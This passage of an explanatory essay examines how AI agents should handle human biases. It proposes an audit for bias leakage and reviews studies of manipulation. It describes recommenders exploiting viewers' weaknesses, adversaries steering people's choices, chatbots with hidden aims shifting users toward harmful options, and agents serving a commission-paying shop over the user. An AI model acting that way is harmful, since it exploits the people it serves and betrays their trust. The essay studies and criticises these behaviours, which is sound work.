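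Even if the psychological explanation is right, these methods distort how much each training example counts, and they don't require the finished model to distort probabilities when it makes choices. An investment assistant trained with KTO might accept favourable bets or refuse them, and the only way to find out is to test its choices. So the success of these methods isn't evidence that an agent should be loss-averse with someone's money.

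There is also a case for giving agents human decision shortcuts. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that shortcuts such as tallying can make an AI system's decisions easier to explain. They also note that people may trust a more human-like agent more, although one that imitates human fallibility can seem untrustworthy. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) adds that good, consistent decisions do not necessarily lead people to accept an agent. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects to removing biases by default, because many of them serve people well in most circumstances, and considers keeping those that work well in the real world.

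An agent should decide whether to use a human shortcut by how well the shortcut works for the person. The fact that people use it is not an additional reason. By this standard, the agent can use tallying where it predicts better than a more complicated method, but it should not copy the walker's present bias, which leaves her 4 units worse off.

The separated design can also account for a person's trust in the agent's advice without giving the agent any bias. Suppose the walker cannot see why the agent recommends the detour and follows its advice 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise she takes the main street and has the doughnut. The advice is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. If a simpler route is worth 7 but makes enough sense to her that she follows it 90 per cent of the time, recommending it is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. The agent should therefore recommend the simpler route. The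 formula already gives this result because π̂ includes the chance that she ignores the agent's advice.

Human biases do belong in an agent's output when someone has asked it to imitate a person. An agent that plays a patient for medical students to practise on should act as frightened of side effects as real patients are, but it should drop the role when it grades the students.

### An audit with three questions

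To find out whether an agent models a bias or has adopted it, a tester can ask three questions about the same situation:

- What will she probably choose?
- Which choice would be best for her?
- Which one do you choose?

The tester then changes something that affects people's choices but should not affect what is best, and checks which answers change. For the walker, the tester could vary whether she orders lunch the evening before or at the shop door. For the last question, the agent should actually place an order for her, since what it says it would do may differ from what it does.

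| Her likely choice | Best for her | Agent's choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stays | Stays | It models the bias without adopting it |
| Moves | Moves | Moves | It has adopted the bias, or treats her impulse as her preference |
| Moves | Stays | Moves | It knows what is best for her but acts on the bias |
| Stays | Stays | Stays | It does not model the bias |

Suppose the agent forecasts that she will pick the doughnut 22 per cent of the time when she chooses the evening before and 68 per cent when she chooses at the door, a shift of 46 points. If the agent's own doughnut orders rise from 5 to 28 per cent, a shift of 23 points, half of her bias has leaked into its decisions. With 100 runs of each version, a shift of less than about 14 points could be chance when the answers are evenly divided, so detecting a small leak takes more runs.

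When all three answers change, the tester should ask the agent why the best choice has changed. If it replies that doughnuts are worth more to her when she can smell them, it may be applying an assumption about her welfare that its designer could defend. That assumption should be discussed with the designer before anyone treats the change as a leak to be repaired.

Each question needs its own session, because an agent that has just described a person's bias may copy it, as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 did with loss aversion. The tester can measure this effect by also asking for the agent's choice straight after the forecast and comparing it with the choice made in a separate session. Repeating the audit with an angry or frightened message from the user tests whether the user's emotion also affects the agent's choice.

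An agent that always orders the café meal would pass the audit for the wrong reason, so the audit also needs a test that should change the answers. If the café's total value falls from 9 to 3, below the doughnut's 4, both the best choice for her and the agent's own choice should switch to the doughnut.

The tester should count shifts in either direction, since many of the models that Kraishan tested shifted the opposite way from people. Yes-or-no questions should be asked in both wordings, such as "Should she go in?" and "Should she walk past?", to catch an agent that tends to say no whatever the question. The tester should also use new situations, since an agent that gives the textbook answer to a famous problem may still show the bias in an unfamiliar one.

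## Acting on knowledge of someone's biases

An assistant that sends the walker on a detour because she gives in to doughnuts uses her weakness to benefit her. Suppose the doughnut shop pays the assistant's owner a commission of 1 for each customer it sends. If she goes in with probability q, the owner earns q on average when she takes the main street and nothing when she takes the detour. An assistant that maximises this commission sends her past the shop. Both assistants can use the same forecast of her behaviour, but the first combines it with her utility and the second with the owner's income.

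### A recommender that knows a viewer's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate this problem with a video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and earns a reward of 1 if she watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe the video's content, such as its genre and story, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Ten matching numbers describe the user's tastes and the tricks that work on her. She finishes the video with probability

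exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the content and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between the tricks and her weaknesses. Only the content affects her welfare. A finished video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, and anything else she might do with the time counts as 0, so a poor match leaves her worse off.

| What the system knows at first | What it maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
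| Nothing | Finished videos | She finishes under 40% at first, and more as it learns |
| Her tastes | Finished videos | Good matches at first, then worse ones as it learns her weaknesses |
| Her weaknesses | Finished videos | Heavy use of tricks at first, then better matches as it learns her tastes |
| Both | Finished videos | She finishes 77%, with an average reward of −2.4 |
| Both | Fit with her tastes | She finishes 46%, with an average reward of about +3 |

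Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's biases than their values. A system that knows only a person's tastes has to offer something the person enjoys, while one that knows only the person's weaknesses can exploit them and give nothing in return. They recommend teaching AI systems values directly, instead of teaching biases and letting the systems deduce values from behaviour.

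The simulation supports this only for the early period. The three systems that start with partial or no knowledge learn the rest from what she watches, and her reward under each moves towards the −2.4 she gets from the fully informed system. Changing the objective has a larger and more lasting effect, raising her reward from −2.4 to +3 with the same knowledge.

Knowing her weaknesses can even help her. The following three videos are invented, but they use the paper's formulas.

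| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she finishes | Value if she does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.80 | 44% | 7 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 71% | 6 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

A system that maximises finished videos picks C, and one that maximises only the fit with her tastes picks A. B is best for her on average, because its cliff-hangers keep her watching a film she will enjoy. A system can find B only with knowledge of which tricks work on her. This assumes that the tricks do her no harm. Gorman and Armstrong point out that in real life such tricks can harm people, for instance by distorting what they want.

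Ignoring biases can also harm people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare, but that assumes people watch what they want to watch. Each video has a probability p of appealing to a user's impulses, in which case she starts the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. Suppose she benefits from five videos on average, each worth 2 to her, and every video takes up time worth 1. After she has had enough, her impulses keep her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average.

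| p | Videos per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction will raise p from 0.5 to 0.8 and count the change as a success. If it then raises p to 0.9, a user who foresees how the visit will go will stop visiting. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

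### Steering people in experiments

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a learned model of how people choose is enough to steer real people. They trained a neural network to predict what people do in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it interact with that network, and tried it on new people.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. Even so, 157 people chose the adversary's target square 70 per cent of the time. The adversary tended to place rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

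In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7, although it had no information about the individual.

The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person receives 20 units and decides how much to invest, the experimenter triples the investment, and the adversary decides how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings gave back a lot in the early rounds to win people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary, using the same model of people, to make the two players' earnings equal. When someone invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20.

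Steering someone's choices works less well with the wrong model of how they decide. In simulations in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, a decision-maker chose the target option 64 per cent of the time when the reward schedule was based on the right model, 55 per cent when it was designed by intuition, and 53 per cent when it was based on the wrong model.

The same researchers then held a competition using the two-option task, with more than 3,000 participants. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that quantitative models steered people best. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several habits, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.

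However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their algorithm, built on the simple idea that people like patterns, beat every other entry. It rewarded the target option at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time and collected about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. The two claims probably refer to different parts of the competition, since this algorithm reacted to each choice and other entries fixed their rewards in advance. If so, an agent that can watch and respond may not need a very accurate model to steer someone.

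In these experiments, a program controlled all the feedback and people had no prior reason to favour either option. Attempts to influence real decisions usually have much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges (changes to how options are presented) that estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for selective publication. The pattern algorithm's effect was 1.16 standard deviations.

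Conversation may be a stronger tool. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three chatbots. A neutral chatbot served the user, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In financial decisions, about 60 per cent of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot, against 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In emotional decisions, about 42 per cent shifted with the manipulative chatbots and 13 per cent with the neutral one. The list of tactics added almost nothing, so here too the objective mattered more than explicit knowledge of people's weaknesses. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot called it helpful,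 so user satisfaction is a poor test of whose interests an agent serves.

### Telling help from exploitation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes four kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Nudging changes how options are arranged, and coercion takes options away. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, and any bad result as a further harm.

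In a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A tester who only counts suspicious phrases could therefore miss a very effective agent.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) characterizes manipulation in terms of a system's incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness alone is only a rough guide. For example, a car that takes the detour without telling the walker may be helping her, while a flashing doughnut advertisement exploits her openly.

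A more direct test changes whose interests are at stake. If the agent recommends the main street more often when the doughnut shop's commission rises from 0 to 1, it is serving the shop. As in the audit, its advice should change if the café meal becomes worse for the walker than the doughnut. The tester can also have the agent explain its reason to the walker the evening before. If the advice works only while she doesn't know the reason for it, it is probably manipulation.

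### Helping someone who can overrule the agent

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study a self-driving car whose passenger has asked it to take her to a vegan restaurant. She discounts hyperbolically, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop. The car proposes each move, and she either allows it or overrides it, which costs her some effort c. She overrides a move a when

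V − Q(a) > c

Here V is the value of her own best plan, and Q(a) is the value of accepting the move and then continuing as she would like. Both are calculated with her own discounting. She assumes that the car will agree with her from the next step on.

The car knows neither how steeply she discounts nor how much effort an override costs her. It starts with 2,000 combinations of the two, discards those that do not fit her responses, and plans by simulating what she would allow. With a steep discounter there were three outcomes:

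- If c was below about 0.2, she overrode the car whenever she disagreed and ended up with a doughnut.
- If c was between 0.21 and 0.4, she stopped the car at the doughnut shop but put up with a detour two steps longer. The car tried the direct route first and switched after she overrode it.
- If c was higher, she let the car drive straight past the shop.

The same thresholds can be worked out for the walker with k = 1. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 2.5, so she stops a car that drives on unless an override costs her more than 3.5. At the start of the street, she values the café at 1.36 by the direct route and 1.04 by the two-step detour. An override cost of 0.32 is enough for her to accept the detour, so the agent has far more influence before she is tempted than during the temptation.

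In a second experiment, the simulated person overestimated how often her moves would go wrong. The machine inferred her error within about ten steps and performed better than she did alone. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the machine the wrong beliefs and the person the right ones, it learned from her overrides to act almost as well as she did. All the people were simulated and behaved as the machine's model assumed, so the study shows that the method can work but not how often real passengers would accept the detour.

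The method depends on objecting taking effort, which a dishonest designer could exploit. If the designer earns a commission from the doughnut shop, the car also has more power over a passenger who can't easily find the override button.

### From advice to control

An agent has several ways to help someone past a temptation. The table applies them to the naive walker with k = 1.

| What the agent does | Effect on her |
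|---|---|
| Informs her at the start that she will give in | She still takes the main street |
| Reminds her at the door how good the café is | None, since she already knows |
| Takes the detour unless she objects | Works if objecting costs her more than 0.32 |
| Offers her a penalty for going in | Works if she agrees and would lose more than 3.5 at once |
| Takes her to the café with no override | Always works, even when the agent is wrong about her |

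Informing her respects her judgement most, but here it doesn't change which route she prefers. Once she knows that the main street leads to the doughnut, she values it at 1.20, still more than the detour's 1.04. Informing her does make the default more acceptable, because the effort needed to stop her objecting falls from 0.32 to 0.16. An agent therefore loses nothing by explaining its detour to her honestly.

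Explanations can also take a long time. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover whose operator distrusts its sensors. The rover could take enough extra measurements to convince the operator, but this might take longer than doing the job the operator's way. A reminder is quick and suits people who forget, such as those the memory-aid assistant helped.

Changing the order of a menu is milder than changing the default, since the person can pick the second item as easily as the first. The order should matter mainly when they are nearly indifferent or not paying attention.

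Self-binding means restricting one's own later choices. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls software for this a commitment interface. For example, someone might install a browser extension that locks her out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day. It is hard to decide how strict such limits should be. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss their own limit by pressing "Ignore Limit".

A weak penalty can be worse than none, because if the walker loses 2 for going in, she still goes in and ends up with 2 instead of 4. A penalty that arrives one step later has to exceed 7 to stop her, because at k = 1 she gives it half the weight. If she knows that she will give in, she should accept a sufficient penalty at the start of the street, where she still prefers the café. If she expects to walk past anyway, the penalty seems pointless to her.

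### When a taste looks like a bias

All these measures can go wrong if the agent mistakes an unusual taste for a bias. Suppose another woman really values the doughnut at 9 and the café at 4. After subtracting 1 for the extra walking, the detour leaves her with 3 instead of 9, while the tempted walker gets 8 instead of 4. If the agent cannot tell the two women apart, the detour does more good than harm on average when the agent is over 60 per cent sure that it is dealing with temptation. Even then, the woman who likes doughnuts loses 6 every morning.

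Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of chips that a guest has just emptied. The guest may love chips or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A refill of salad would be fine. Not every guest has trouble resisting nuts, though, so a host who knows only what tempts most people will misjudge unusual guests.

One reply is to rely on consent. If the walker has asked for help getting past the doughnut shop, the agent no longer has to guess whether she regards going in as a mistake. Her consent covers that shop and not, say, her clothes shopping. She must also be able to withdraw it, though if she can do so instantly, she will do it at the door. Delaying withdrawal until the next morning would prevent this, but would also hold her to the plan for a day if she has sincerely changed her mind. That matters little for lunch but could be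 unacceptable for a medical decision.

Another reply is to keep the agent's actions reversible. An easy veto at the start of the street protects the woman who likes doughnuts, because she wants one from the beginning and will object at once. The tempted walker still plans to eat at the café, so she has little reason to object if the agent explains the detour. But if a veto takes a lot of effort, the agent can learn little about what either woman wants from her silence. A veto also fails to protect someone who truly enjoys doughnuts more once she can smell them. She accepts the detour and never finds out what she missed, so the agent still needs a normative assumption about which of her preferences counts. A year of detours may also change her habits, which would be harder to undo than one lunch.

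The most cautious reply is that the agent should act only where her considered judgement is clear. If she orders the café meal the evening before, regrets the doughnuts and has asked for help, it can take the detour by default. If these signs conflict, it should tell her what it expects to happen and let her choose the route. Some people who would have welcomed more help will then go without it, but that is acceptable when the agent might be wrong about them, and they can still ask for help.
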